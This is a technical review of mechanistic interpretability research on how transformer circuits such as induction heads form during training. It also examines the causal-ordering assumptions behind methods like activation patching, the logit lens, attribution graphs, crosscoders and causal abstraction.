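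Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads account for most in-context learning. They use the term to mean that a model predicts later tokens better because it has more text to draw on, and they measured it as the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th. In models with at least two layers, this difference rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, did not show this rise.

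This timing is weak evidence of causation. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that they had only 15 points in time for large models, and that both changes could have a common cause, such as the network learning to combine heads in different layers. Finding the same timing in more models adds less evidence than it seems to, because a common cause would make the two changes coincide in every model. A Granger test would not help either, because a series with a single jump predicts any other series that jumps at about the same time.

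Their interventions are stronger evidence. In one, they let each head mix a token's key with that of the token before it:

new key(t) = a · key(t) + (1−a) · key(t−1)

Training sets the value of a, between 0 and 1, separately for each head. With this change, a single layer can do what an induction head does, and one-layer models did develop in-context learning. Deeper models developed it earlier than usual. But the change also makes it easier to form any other mechanism that uses the previous token, so it does not affect induction heads alone.

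Olsson and colleagues also removed heads from trained models. In small models without MLPs, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. This shows what the heads do in those networks, but not whether the networks needed them to learn anything else. The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still cites both the coincidence in timing and the removal experiments as support for the explanation.

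### Holding one part fixed during training

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, intervened throughout training. Their two-layer transformers saw two images with random labels, then one of the images again, and had to give its label. Accuracy stayed at about 50 per cent while the models guessed between the two labels, then rose suddenly to almost 100 per cent.

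The study used clamping, which sets chosen activations to ideal values at every training step while the rest of the network learns. It identified three parts that have to develop: copying information from the previous token, matching the current image to the earlier one, and copying the label to the output. The loss fell smoothly when only the matching or only the label copying remained to be learned, but the sudden drop returned when two parts had to develop together.

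For example, suppose a network has to make a·b·c equal to 1 and starts with each number at 0.1. Training increases a at a rate proportional to (1 − abc)·bc, which is about 0.01. If b and c were already 1, this would be 0.9, or 90 times as large. When all three numbers are being learned, progress is slow until they have grown, and then it accelerates. An ability can therefore appear suddenly even though nothing new began at that step.

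The order in which heads appear can also be misleading. In the full network, the second-layer heads became induction heads one after another. Singh and colleagues then trained the network repeatedly from the same starting weights, each time with only one second-layer head active. Every head learned the task without the others, so the later heads had not needed the earlier ones. The head that had emerged second in the full network was the third slowest to learn when it was the only one active.

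### Removing the reason to copy

If in-context learning depends on induction heads, preventing the heads from forming should also prevent in-context learning. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this by training a model with a billion parameters while ignoring the loss at every token that a model could predict by continuing an earlier repetition. Ignoring the loss at these tokens, which made up 31.7 per cent of the training data, removed most of the incentive to copy. For comparison, they trained another model normally.

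At step 5,000, the ordinary model correctly continued 93.7 per cent of repeated random sequences, while the new model continued 13.3 per cent. A control that ignored the same number of tokens at random reached 93.5 per cent, so the drop came from which tokens the new model ignored. By the end of training, the ordinary model had developed 12 heads that strongly matched repeated patterns, and the new model had developed only one.

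The researchers then tested tasks whose answers the models could not copy, such as naming the capital of Egypt after seeing other countries with their capitals. Average accuracy was 20.6 per cent for the ordinary model and 19.5 per cent for the new one. When the examples never contained the right answer, the new model did better, with 22.1 per cent against the ordinary model's 15.1 per cent. The ability emerged at about the same time in both models.

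The measure that Olsson and colleagues used explains part of the apparent conflict. The ordinary model's sudden gain at the 500th token came mainly from text it could copy, and no sudden gain appeared on tokens that neither model could predict by copying. Olsson and colleagues therefore have good evidence about copying, but their timing result does not extend to in-context learning in the broader sense of learning a task from examples.

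The new model kept about a third of the ordinary model's ability to copy, so the experiment does not rule out that weak induction heads are enough. A stricter version, which also ignored near-repetitions, reduced copying by 89 per cent. The resulting model did worse than the ordinary model on most tasks in the standard test, but better on most when the examples excluded the answer. The stricter version also removed more than half of the training signal, which makes the model's failures harder to interpret.

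Building copying into a network also affects how it develops. According to *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), models with a dedicated copying component formed 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, and were better at copying. Training seems to form many induction heads because copying reduces the loss, and fewer when another component already copies.

### Heads that change role

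*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) followed individual heads through the training of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000. Function-vector heads, whose outputs represent the task shown in the examples, appeared at about step 16,000. Many of the function-vector heads had earlier behaved like induction heads, and the study found no heads that changed in the other direction.

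In the trained models, removing function-vector heads greatly reduced performance on tasks learned from examples. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads did no more damage than removing random heads, as long as the strongest function-vector heads stayed in place.

Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may be a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism. Alternatively, the heads may combine induction with other functions, which lowers their induction scores. The order of appearance fits both explanations. Şahin and colleagues provide a better test, because function-vector heads still developed and still mattered for the tasks in their model with little copying. Strong induction heads are therefore probably not a necessary stage, though a weaker form of induction might be.

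A head's direct contribution can fall during training while the head still acts through later layers, so a falling score does not prove that it has lost its old role. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) tracked heads that favour copied answers while OLMo-2-7B trained. Their direct contribution peaked at 0.71 nats after 9 billion tokens and fell below 0.10 by 336 billion. Yet silencing copying heads had as large an effect after 1,049 billion tokens as after 168 billion.

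### Moving a circuit to the start of training

Fittschen and colleagues tested a developmental cause by changing the weights that training starts from. They trained a donor model on 100 million words of English, then replaced its tokenizer, token vectors and output layer, restarted the optimiser, and trained it on other English text. Any benefit from the first stage had to pass through the weights they kept.

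The donor improved much faster than a model that started from random weights, but most of its advantage disappeared once the other model had formed its own induction heads, after 15 to 30 million words. Fittschen and colleagues treat this only as a correlation. They tested for a causal link by copying parts of the donor into a random model, or by replacing the same parts of the donor with random weights. The table shows the share of the donor's advantage that each model had after 30 million words.

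| Parts | Copied into a random model | Randomised in the donor |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | 14% | 30% |
| Six heads of the induction circuit | 15% | 59% |
| First layer and the six circuit heads | 79% | 6% |
| First layer and six random heads | 37% | 28% |

The circuit accounts for most of the early advantage, and its parts depend on each other. The first layer alone recovers 14 per cent of the advantage and the six heads alone recover 15 per cent, but together they recover 79 per cent. The first layer's MLP supplies a constant signal that the other heads need to find the previous token.

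The copied weights might also have carried knowledge of English. To rule this out, Fittschen and colleagues built the circuit by hand, using measurements of the donor but none of its weights. A random model with this circuit reached a perplexity of 70.5, compared with 70.9 for the full donor and 88.4 for a random start. The method resembles exchanging caches between base and fine-tuned models, except that the exchange is between two stages of training.

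The experiment also shows that an early cause can stop mattering. After 300 million words, the better starting point was a donor that had been trained on bracket sequences and had formed no induction heads. Researchers who intervene on training therefore need to specify when they measure the effect.

The 2025 and 2026 studies differ on how far the starting weights determine where induction heads form. Fittschen and colleagues trained a network body three times from the same random starting weights and found no induction head in the same place in all three runs. Şahin and colleagues inserted states from step 5,000 into their untrained model and found that some heads already tended slightly towards pattern matching. Several of those heads were among the strongest at the end of training. But Şahin and colleagues' models also started with the same token vectors, whereas Fittschen and colleagues'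 runs differed in token vectors, tokenizer and data order.

### When suppression comes too late

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) studies BERT, which learns to fill in missing words. Between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps, some attention heads began to attend to grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. Soon afterwards, the model became better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

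To test whether the ability depended on this attention pattern, the researchers added a term to the loss that penalised or rewarded attention between related words. They compared the models after 100,000 steps.

| Treatment of the attention pattern | Loss | Grammar accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.77 | 74% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
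| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

Penalising the pattern throughout training reduced the model's grammatical ability and removed the sudden rise in that ability. Chen and colleagues conclude that the pattern is necessary for the ability to develop. That is too strong, because the penalised model still scored 67 per cent, and guessing would give 50. The penalty also discourages heads from attending to the most useful words, so it may lower performance directly as well as by impeding development. Even so, the experiment is better causal evidence than the order of the two changes, especially since the strength of the pattern did not predict ability across ordinary training runs.

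The effect depended on when the penalty ended. A short penalty at the start of training slightly lowered the loss, perhaps because the model learned other useful patterns first. Models without the grammatical pattern began to develop another strategy at about step 6,000. Ending the penalty during that change produced the worst models. When the penalty lasted much longer, the sudden rise in grammatical attention never occurred.

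### Shuffled data as an experiment

If a model sees its training texts in random order, researchers can draw causal conclusions from that order without intervening. Lesci and colleagues use this to measure memorisation, which they define as the effect of training on a text on how well the model predicts that text. This effect is difficult to measure because nobody can observe how well the same model would have predicted the text without training on it.

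Their method, difference-in-differences, comes from economics. Let T(c) be the average log-probability at checkpoint c of texts that the model trained on at step g, and let V(c) be the average for texts that it never trained on. The estimated effect is:

[ T(c) − T(g−1) ] − [ V(c) − V(g−1) ]

Suppose the trained texts go from −5,000 to −4,950 nats and the others go from −5,100 to −5,070. The trained texts gained 50 nats, but the others gained 30 because the model was improving in general, so the estimate of memorisation is 20 nats. Comparing only the final values would give 120 nats, which includes the 100-nat difference that existed before the model trained on the texts.

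The method needs two assumptions. The first, parallel trends, is that the trained texts would have improved as much as the others if the model had not trained on them. If the trained texts were mostly computer code, and the model was improving on code by 45 nats anyway, the true effect would be only 5 nats. The second is that training on a text has no effect before it happens. Although no cause acts backwards, this assumption can fail if an earlier batch contained a copy of the text. The starting value of −5,000 would then already include some memorisation, and the estimate would be too low.

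Lesci and colleagues analysed the first pass of Pythia models through deduplicated training text. Random shuffling makes parallel trends plausible because it spreads different kinds of text evenly over the training steps. The causal conclusion depends more on this random assignment than on the order of the steps.

Lesci and colleagues found stronger and more lasting memorisation in larger models. The smallest, with 70 million parameters, showed no lasting memorisation. In the others, the effect of a text levelled off about 25,000 steps after the model was trained on it. At the end of the first pass through the training data, memorisation was strongest for the most recent texts. The researchers suggest this is because the learning rate falls during training, so late updates overwrite less of what came just before.

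### Gaps between checkpoints

Researchers rarely have the weights from every training step. They work with checkpoints, which are saved copies of the network, so the number of steps between checkpoints is the sampling interval of any study that follows a network through training. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) notes that Pythia provides 154 checkpoints for each model size, an unusually large number. Most of them are 1,000 steps apart.

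In Pythia, 1,000 training steps cover about 2.1 billion tokens. The change that Olsson and colleagues observed lasted about 2.5 billion tokens, so only one or two checkpoints spaced 1,000 steps apart would fall within it. If one structure formed 200 steps before another, both would usually first appear in the same checkpoint. Yin and Steinhardt used only eight checkpoints, which is enough to separate changes at steps 1,000 and 16,000 but could miss a temporary role in between.

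The spacing also affects the estimates of memorisation. Lesci and colleagues had to treat all texts from 1,000 consecutive steps as if the model had trained on them at once. Their "instantaneous" effect therefore averages over texts used up to 999 steps before the checkpoint, and some forgetting may already have occurred.

Saving more checkpoints helps with these problems. Şahin and colleagues saved one every 100 steps, which let them see that the single strong pattern-matching head in their model developed gradually over 1,800 steps. Chen and colleagues had wider gaps between checkpoints and estimated the missing values from neighbouring ones. They dated each change to the step where the curve bent upwards most sharply, so the date depends partly on these estimates and on the distance over which they measured the slope.

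Even with a checkpoint at every step, researchers would still have to choose a scale for what they measure. Suppose an internal score rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 over 1,000 steps, and an ability equals the cube of that score because three parts have to work together. If researchers count each as having appeared once it passes 0.3, the internal structure appears at step 300 and the ability at about step 670. Both values come from the same weights at every step, and the delay of about 370 steps comes entirely from the cube and the threshold.

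## Which orderings do interpretability methods presuppose?

Interpretability researchers usually study transformers by overwriting states, decoding them, or graphing how features affect each other, and rarely run Granger tests. The formulas behind these three methods contain no time axis, but each method relies on some ordering. Researchers also often describe the results in temporal terms, such as an "early" site or an "intermediate" step.

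| Method | What the researcher does | Ordering it relies on | Conclusion at risk without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching, path patching, causal tracing | Changes a state or a connection and recomputes the rest | The causal graph only | The change in output is an effect of the patch |
| Logit lens, layer-by-layer probes | Reads information from each layer in turn | Depth as the order of reasoning | The model reasons in the order in which the information appears |
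| Attribution graphs | Splits each feature's activation into contributions from other features | Layer and position together | One feature contributed to another |
| Crosscoders | Finds features that several layers share | One starting layer for each feature | One feature affects another and not the reverse |
| Circuits averaged over positions | Gives each connection one score for the whole text | Layer order on a fixed text | Each arrow between components has one direction |
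| Causal abstraction | Matches groups of states to the variables of a simpler model | A grouping that preserves the order of the graph | The network follows the steps of the simpler model |
| Back-patching | Copies a late state into an early layer of a second run | The order of the two runs | The late state led to the new answer |

### Patching and the causal graph

Activation patching relies only on the causal graph, which determines what to recompute after the researcher replaces a state. It therefore doesn't need a lag, a past for each variable, or a choice between depth and position.

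Causal tracing uses patching to find where a model retrieves a fact. Researchers add random noise to the vectors of the subject, such as "Imagine" in a question about who performed the song, so that the model loses the answer. They then restore the original states one at a time and see which ones bring the answer back. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, do the reverse. They insert one noisy state, at position i and layer l, into an otherwise normal run and measure the effect on the probability P of the right answer:

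IE(i,l) = P(normal run) − P(patched run)

The two versions can give different results when either of two states is enough to produce the answer. Similarly, inserting a name mover head's output had an effect of a different size than removing it.

Path patching changes only what one component receives from another. The sending component keeps its original output, so its other effects don't change. Path patching therefore tests one route through the graph, whereas replacing a state tests every route that starts at that state.

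Patching a single position also leaves other paths to the output intact, because one token's state is not a cut. If a researcher replaces only h(2,3) on the grid of 3 layers by 3 positions, h(3,3) still depends on the original h(2,1) and h(2,2). An unchanged output therefore doesn't show that the model makes no use of the information in the original h(2,3).

Causal tracing often finds large effects at the subject in the lower or middle layers and at the last token in the upper layers. Researchers call these the early site and the late site, but "early" and "late" refer to depth, not time. During decoding, a "late" state can even be a cause of an "early" state at a later position, through the sampled tokens.

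Researchers also use patching to evaluate whole circuits. They replace the signals from outside the circuit and check whether the circuit's output stays close to the full model's, a property called faithfulness. These replacements change the inputs to the circuit's own components. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits. Among circuits found by four automatic search methods, the one with the higher faithfulness score agreed less often with the model's answers on new prompts in 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs.

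The choice of replacement values strongly affects the score's accuracy. In pairs that Geng and colleagues built by editing a known circuit for comparing years, the score was wrong 4.4 per cent of the time when the replacements were signals from other prompts and 53.4 per cent when they were zeros. Restoring some of the original signals reversed 96 of 100 selected errors. Their test on new prompts also replaces outside signals, so it is not a fully independent standard. Still, a correct causal graph evidently does not guarantee a fair comparison.

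### Depth as a sequence of thoughts

The logit lens applies the network's output layer to a state from a middle layer, which gives the next-token prediction the model would make if it stopped there. A probe estimates one chosen quantity from the state. Patchscopes inserts the state into a second prompt that leads the model to describe what the state contains. When researchers apply any of these methods to successive layers, the results look like a sequence of thoughts.

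Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, used Patchscopes on two-step questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model has to find the performer, John Lennon, and then his wife, Yoko Ono. On questions that Llama 2 7B answered correctly, the intermediate answer first became readable at layer 8.9 on average, at the end of the first step's description (here "Imagine"). The final answer first became readable at layer 16.2 on average, at the last token. This is consistent with the model taking the first step in lower layers and the second in higher ones.

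Longer questions complicate this account. On four-step questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, Liu and colleagues could read the final answer at the last token from layer 4.24 on average, but the first intermediate answer at the subject only from layer 5.61. They did not find this reversed order on two-step questions. They propose that lower layers recall facts relevant to several steps at once, and that attention in higher layers selects the answer.

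A state in layer 4 can't be computed from a state in layer 5. If both averages covered the same questions and gave the layer where each fact first appears, the final answer could not have come from the intermediate answer at the subject. But Patchscopes finds each fact in only some of the questions, so the averages cover different sets. It also misses information stored in a form that the second prompt doesn't bring out. In the other model, GPT-J, the averages follow the expected order on four-step questions, with 5.37 for the first intermediate answer and 9.47 for the final one, though they come from only 42 questions. The results give good reason to doubt that models always work step by step up the layers, but they do not establish a different causal order.

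### Decodable but unused

A fact that appears at the right layer may still play no part in the answer. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, tested this in a task with a known formula. They trained small transformers with 10 layers to extract one digit of a number N written in base B. D gives the position of the digit, counted from zero on the right, and the answer is:

⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

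The brackets mean rounding down, and "mod B" means the remainder after division by B. For N = 255, B = 10 and D = 1, the quotient is 25.5, which rounds down to 25. Dividing 25 by 10 leaves a remainder of 5, the tens digit of 255. N ranged from 0 to 999 and B from 2 to 30. Three separately trained models averaged 99.83 per cent accuracy on combinations of N and B that were not in their training data.

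The formula suggests a sequence of steps, and linear probes found all of them. R² is the share of a quantity's variance that a probe can predict. At the position of D, it was 1.00 for B^D at layer 0 and 0.96 for the quotient at layer 2. For the final answer, it peaked at 0.94 at layer 9 of an output position. A researcher with only these results could easily conclude that the network calculates the power, divides, and then takes the remainder.

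Darade and Thorat then tested what the output positions read from the position of D. They replaced the keys and values that these positions read there with those from another prompt, the donor, and left the state itself unchanged. Suppose the correct answer is the tens digit of 255 for the original prompt and the tens digit of 730 for the donor. If the output positions used the quotient stored at D, they would now receive 73 instead of 25.5, and the model would output 3.

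When the donor differed only in N or only in B, the models always kept their original answer. When it differed only in D, they gave the donor's answer 99.84 per cent of the time. This route therefore carried information about which digit the prompt asked for to the output positions. The states at D also contained the quotient, but the route did not carry it to the answer.

Darade and Thorat got similar results when they blocked attention from the output positions to D. Accuracy stayed at 99.75 per cent when they blocked it in layers 4 to 9, but fell to 91.04 per cent for layers 2 to 9 and 35.06 per cent for layers 1 to 9. Attention in layer 1 reads the state from layer 0, before the quotient is most readable. Replacing the keys and values in layer 1 alone produced the donor's answer 67.63 per cent of the time, less often than replacing them in every layer, because the other layers still carried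 the original D.

The training data may explain this result. Darade and Thorat presented N, B and D in all six orders. In four of them, N or B comes after D, so the causal mask prevents the state at D from containing the quotient. A model that relied on the quotient there would fail on those prompts. A model trained only on prompts with D last might learn to use the quotient, so the result doesn't show that networks generally ignore such quantities.

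The experiment also does not rule out division elsewhere. Darade and Thorat found that N, B and D reach the output positions by mostly separate routes, but did not work out how those positions combine the three, so the quotient could still be computed there.

Untrained networks with the same design already contained much of the information that the probes found. For the quotient at D, training closed at most about a third of the remaining gap to perfect readability. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg propose checking for this problem by testing whether an equally simple probe can read the quantity from the input. Here a linear function of N, B and D reached an R² of only 0.50 for the quotient, so such a probe could not. Comparing with untrained networks is a useful additional check because even random layers can make a quantity easier to read.

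In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish the information a state contains from the information later computation uses. Probes at each layer test only for the first, and ordering their results by depth doesn't establish a causal chain.

### Attribution graphs and fixed attention

An attribution graph shows how features contribute to one prediction on one text. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds these graphs with a cross-layer transcoder, a network trained to imitate the MLPs using interpretable features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. The graph's nodes are active features, input tokens, possible output tokens, and error terms that supply what the transcoder fails to reproduce.

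The weight of the arrow from feature s to feature t is the activation of s multiplied by the strength of all direct routes between them:

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

The contributions along the incoming arrows add up to the input of t. These arrows come only from lower layers and from the same or earlier positions, so the graph is consistent with the partial order of the transformer on a fixed text. An arrow can skip many layers, and the method needs no maximum lag.

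Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention weights and normalisation scaling factors at their values on the given text so that the contributions add up. The graph can then show what information moved between tokens, but not why the model attended to one token rather than another. Suppose a head reads two tokens with values 1 and 0 and gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.1, so its output is 0.9. If removing a feature at the first token changes only that token's key, the weights might become 0.2 and 0.8, and the output would fall to 0.2. With the weights held fixed, however, the graph has no arrow from the feature to the output.

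One of Ameisen and colleagues' examples may contain such a gap. The prompt gives the name "The National Digital Analytics Group" and the first letter of its acronym, and the model completes the acronym. The word "National" has little influence in the graph, and they suspect it mainly affects attention. They check their graphs by changing features in the original model, and the effects generally match the graphs' predictions, with some deviations.

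Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, restore much of the missing explanation. Before softmax, an attention score is the product of a query and a key, and both come from states that a sparse autoencoder can split into features. If feature i has activation a(i) and direction v(i) at the query's position, and feature j has activation b(j) and direction v(j) at the key's position, the main part of the score is:

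Σ a(i) · b(j) · v(i)ᵀ W_QK v(j), summed over all pairs of i and j

W_QK combines the learned query and key matrices. Each term shows how much one pair of features raises or lowers the score.

In one example, a text mentions Aunt Sally and ends with the word "Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The original graph linked the first "Sally" to the prediction, which shows only that the model copied the name. Using the new method, Kamath and colleagues found that the relevant heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts or uncles in particular. When they suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature in the keys of these heads, the model predicted other common names for aunts.

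They had to change roughly 3 to 10 per cent of all heads to get this effect. When they held the attention of the other heads constant, changing fewer than half as many was enough. They attribute this difference to self-repair. The method explains attention scores but not the competition between tokens that softmax creates. A token can gain attention because another token's score falls, and finding such cases still takes manual inspection.

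Kamath and colleagues also restricted arrows to neighbouring layers, with features placed in the residual stream at every layer, because influence between distant layers can pass through a huge number of combinations of heads. Each arrow then passes through at most one head in sequence, so the researchers can calculate each head's share of the influence. The drawbacks are that contributions through the MLPs are no longer linear and that the arrows may describe only the prompt under study.

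Other papers explain attention without this kind of graph. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the space where queries meet keys into a few interpretable parts. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* identifies the signals that make a head attend to a pair of tokens, using a single run of the model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead simplifies attention itself, by training a model to use sparser attention. Accounting for 90 per cent of an average arrow then took 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens and 3.4 times fewer heads than in ordinary GPT-2.

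*DifFRACT* (2026), which extends circuit tracing to diffusion models, still holds attention at its observed values. It also studies one denoising step at a time, so its graphs leave out how one step affects the next. Error nodes have no incoming arrows, so a path that includes one seems to start there, even though earlier states helped produce the error. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) adds an error node at every layer and token position, as is usual, and reports what share of the influence on the output avoids these nodes.

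### How merging states creates a cycle

Attribution graphs keep each layer and position separate, which makes them large. Merging states produces simpler graphs but can lose the order of the layers. Suppose variable A covers layers 1 and 3, and variable B covers layer 2. Layer 1 affects layer 2, so A affects B. Layer 2 affects layer 3, so B affects A. The merged graph therefore contains a cycle, even though the network has none.

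Some numbers make this concrete. Let A₁ and A₃ be the two parts of A, with:

B = 2A₁ and A₃ = A₁ + B

If A₁ is 3, then B is 6, A₃ is 9, and the average of A is 6. Setting B to 0 lowers both A₃ and the average to 3. Setting A₁ to 0 lowers B to 0. Both effects are real, and neither depends on anything moving backwards through the network.

A researcher can give the merged variable A an average of 5 by setting both A₁ and A₃ to 5, which makes B equal to 10. Setting A₁ to 0 and A₃ to 10 gives the same average but makes B equal to 0. The effect of A on B therefore has no single value until the researcher specifies how to set A₁ and A₃.

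Merging one group of states is safe if no path leaves the group and later returns. A block of neighbouring layers meets this condition, and so does a stretch of neighbouring tokens. A researcher who merges several groups at once needs to check the whole new graph for cycles, because group A may affect group B in one part of the network while B affects A in another. Some statistical work allows such cycles. *Relaxing partition admissibility in Cluster-DAGs* (2025) develops rules for reasoning about interventions when the variables are in arbitrary groups.

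### Features that span several layers

A crosscoder merges layers on purpose. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced it as a sparse autoencoder that can read and reconstruct several layers at once. In the basic version, the activations of all features on a given input are:

f = ReLU( Σ W(l) · h(l) + b ), summed over the layers l

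Here h(l) is the state at layer l, W(l) and b are learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. One feature can then represent a concept that persists through many layers. In an example by Lindsey and colleagues, single-layer dictionaries would need 13 features to represent three concepts, while a crosscoder needs only three.

Lindsey and colleagues call this version acausal. A feature's activation may depend on layer 18 even though the feature also helps reconstruct layer 1. An arrow between two such features has no reliable direction, because each may draw on layers both above and below the other's. The features can still be a good summary of what the layers share.

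Two variants restore the layer order. In the weakly causal variant that Lindsey and colleagues tested most, each feature reads one layer and reconstructs that layer and all later ones. In the strictly causal variant, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and predicts the MLP outputs from that layer onward. The cross-layer transcoder used in attribution graphs is strictly causal. In both variants, the layer a feature reads fixes its place in the order, although its effects extend over many layers. With this restriction, weakly causal crosscoders needed three to four times as many features to match the acausal version.

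A method can get the direction of causation right but still misidentify the path. Suppose layer 3 writes a feature, layer 6 erases it, and layer 8 writes it again. A crosscoder may link the feature at layer 3 directly to its effect at layer 10 and leave out the erasure and the second write. Lindsey and colleagues warn that a crosscoder's causal description probably differs from that of the model itself.

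Many crosscoder features may also span fewer layers than they seem to. *fmxcoders* finds that, on average, only one or two layers effectively drive the activation of a standard crosscoder feature, even though the weights that reconstruct the layers are spread evenly. If one layer dominates, a researcher can use it to place the feature in order. If two layers drive the activation, the problem remains, since A in the example above covers only two.

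### Circuits averaged over positions and texts

Many automatic methods for finding circuits give each connection one score for the whole text by adding up its effects at all positions. On a fixed text, this doesn't create cycles between components in different layers, because every arrow between layers goes from a lower layer to a higher one. During decoding, it can create cycles, because the top layer at one position affects the bottom layer at the next through the sampled token. After the positions are merged, the top and bottom layers each affect the other. Merging all layers at each position instead would preserve the order of the text in both cases.

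Even without cycles, adding up a connection's effects across positions can hide what a circuit does. If a connection raises a score by 100 at one position and lowers it by 95 at another, its total effect is 5. Conversely, a connection with small effects at many positions can outrank one with a large effect at the single position that matters.

Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, measured both problems with edge attribution patching on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. Changing only whether scores of opposite sign could cancel when added up changed 17.1 per cent of the connections in the top 1 per cent. Using the largest effect at any position instead of the total changed 17.5 per cent. Fewer than 4 per cent changed when they used the same method on different subsets of the data.

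Position-aware edge attribution patching scores each connection separately at each position. It also scores the connections between positions, which pass through the query, key and value of an attention head. To test one of these, it replaces a single query, key or value with the corresponding one from another prompt, recalculates the head's output, and uses the gradient to estimate the effect on the prediction. Unlike an attribution graph with fixed attention, this calculation includes changes in the attention weights.

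On a task where the model has to complete a year later than a given one, position-aware circuits matched the full model's behaviour about as well as ordinary circuits did, with orders of magnitude fewer connections. Connections are counted separately at each position, and position-aware circuits have fewer because they leave out positions where a component does nothing useful.

Real texts vary in length, and the fifth token of one sentence may be unrelated to the fifth token of another. Haklay and colleagues divide each text into labelled stretches, such as the subject of the sentence, and match these across texts. "War" and "Black Plague" can then be matched despite their different lengths. Because each stretch consists of neighbouring tokens, this grouping preserves the order of the text. A language model can choose and apply the labels, and the resulting circuits did about as well as those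 from human labels.

Averaging over texts can also combine separate mechanisms into one circuit. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed arithmetic problems with a task where the model must recall which object is in which box. A single circuit for the mixture in Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on the boxes, where a score of 1 matches the full model. The arithmetic circuit scored −0.17 on the boxes, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on arithmetic. The mixed circuit could handle both tasks because it contained parts of both of these circuits.

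The same can happen within one task. In Qwen2.5 7B, a circuit for recalling the first object in a list scored 0.93 on that position but only 0.27 on the eighth. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of task variants and found that each variant's circuit worked for the other in only 43 pairs. An averaged circuit may therefore contain routes that never operate together on any one text.

The size of a circuit's parts also matters. Li and Subramani found that when circuits were built from whole attention heads and MLPs, removing a task's own circuit damaged performance on that task only slightly more than removing other tasks' circuits did (0.7 percentage points more with the EAP-ig method). Circuits made of single MLP units were much more specific to their tasks, but they varied so much between texts that typically only about 4 per cent of each text's circuit belonged to the circuit shared across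 texts.

### Matching a network to a simpler model

Causal abstraction tests whether a network implements a simpler causal model. Suppose the simpler model adds three numbers by first calculating S = a + b and then S + c. A researcher proposes that a certain state in the network holds S. To test this, they take that state from a run on 5, 3 and 7, where S is 8, and insert it into a run on 1, 2 and 4. The simpler model predicts 8 + 4 = 12, and the network passes if it also answers 12.

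Researchers call this an interchange intervention. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), the simpler model is an exact abstraction if the network matches it in every such test, and an approximate one if it matches in only some. The test is stronger than a probe because the network must use the inserted value as the simpler model predicts.

Geiger and colleagues break one main kind of abstraction into three operations, which affect order differently. Marginalisation removes a variable and connects its causes directly to its effects, so the remaining variables keep their order. Merging values, for example by replacing exact numbers with "high" and "low", doesn't reverse any arrow either, but merging variables can create a cycle.

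In the example with A₁, B and A₃, setting B to 0 leaves A₁ at 3 and makes A₃ equal to 3 as well. Normally, A₃ is 3 only when A₁ is 1. The two parts of A now imply different values, so no single value in the simpler model describes the network. A researcher who tests only replacements of A could miss this. Marginalising out A₃ avoids the problem and leaves a simple arrow from A₁ to B.

A successful simpler model requires only that S affect the final sum and that the sum not affect S. The order of its steps need not match the order in which the whole network processes its inputs. Even if a state at layer 10 passes the test for S, other states may have begun processing c at layer 2.

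### Sending a late state back to an early layer

Biran and colleagues used an intervention, back-patching, that appears to run against the order of the layers. They recorded a state at a later layer, inserted it at an earlier layer in the same position of the same prompt, and let the network continue. They tried this on two-step questions that a model got wrong even though it could answer each step separately. In up to 66 per cent of these cases, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer.

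Back-patching uses two runs, so every cause still comes before its effect. If layer 20 of the first run supplies the state for layer 5 of the second, the added arrow goes from the first run to the second. Within the second run, back-patching is an ordinary intervention that sets a state to a chosen value. In a model with 32 layers, this state then passes through layers 6 to 32, for a total of 47 layers across both runs.

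Biran and colleagues attribute some failures to the model computing the intermediate answer too late, when the remaining layers no longer contain the knowledge needed for the second step. Back-patching supports this explanation, because the network's own weights can complete some failed questions when lower layers receive a later state. The timing of the first step fits less consistently, since the intermediate answer became readable later on failed questions than on correct ones in four of the six models, but earlier in the other two.

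A corrected answer doesn't show that the inserted state contained the intermediate answer, since running some layers twice may help for other reasons. A stricter test would insert a state from a question about a different song and check whether the model names the spouse of that song's performer. The 66 per cent also counts every failure that at least one back-patch could repair, and a model with 32 layers offers 496 ways to choose a later layer and an earlier one. It doesn't measure how many failures a researcher could repair without knowing the right answer.

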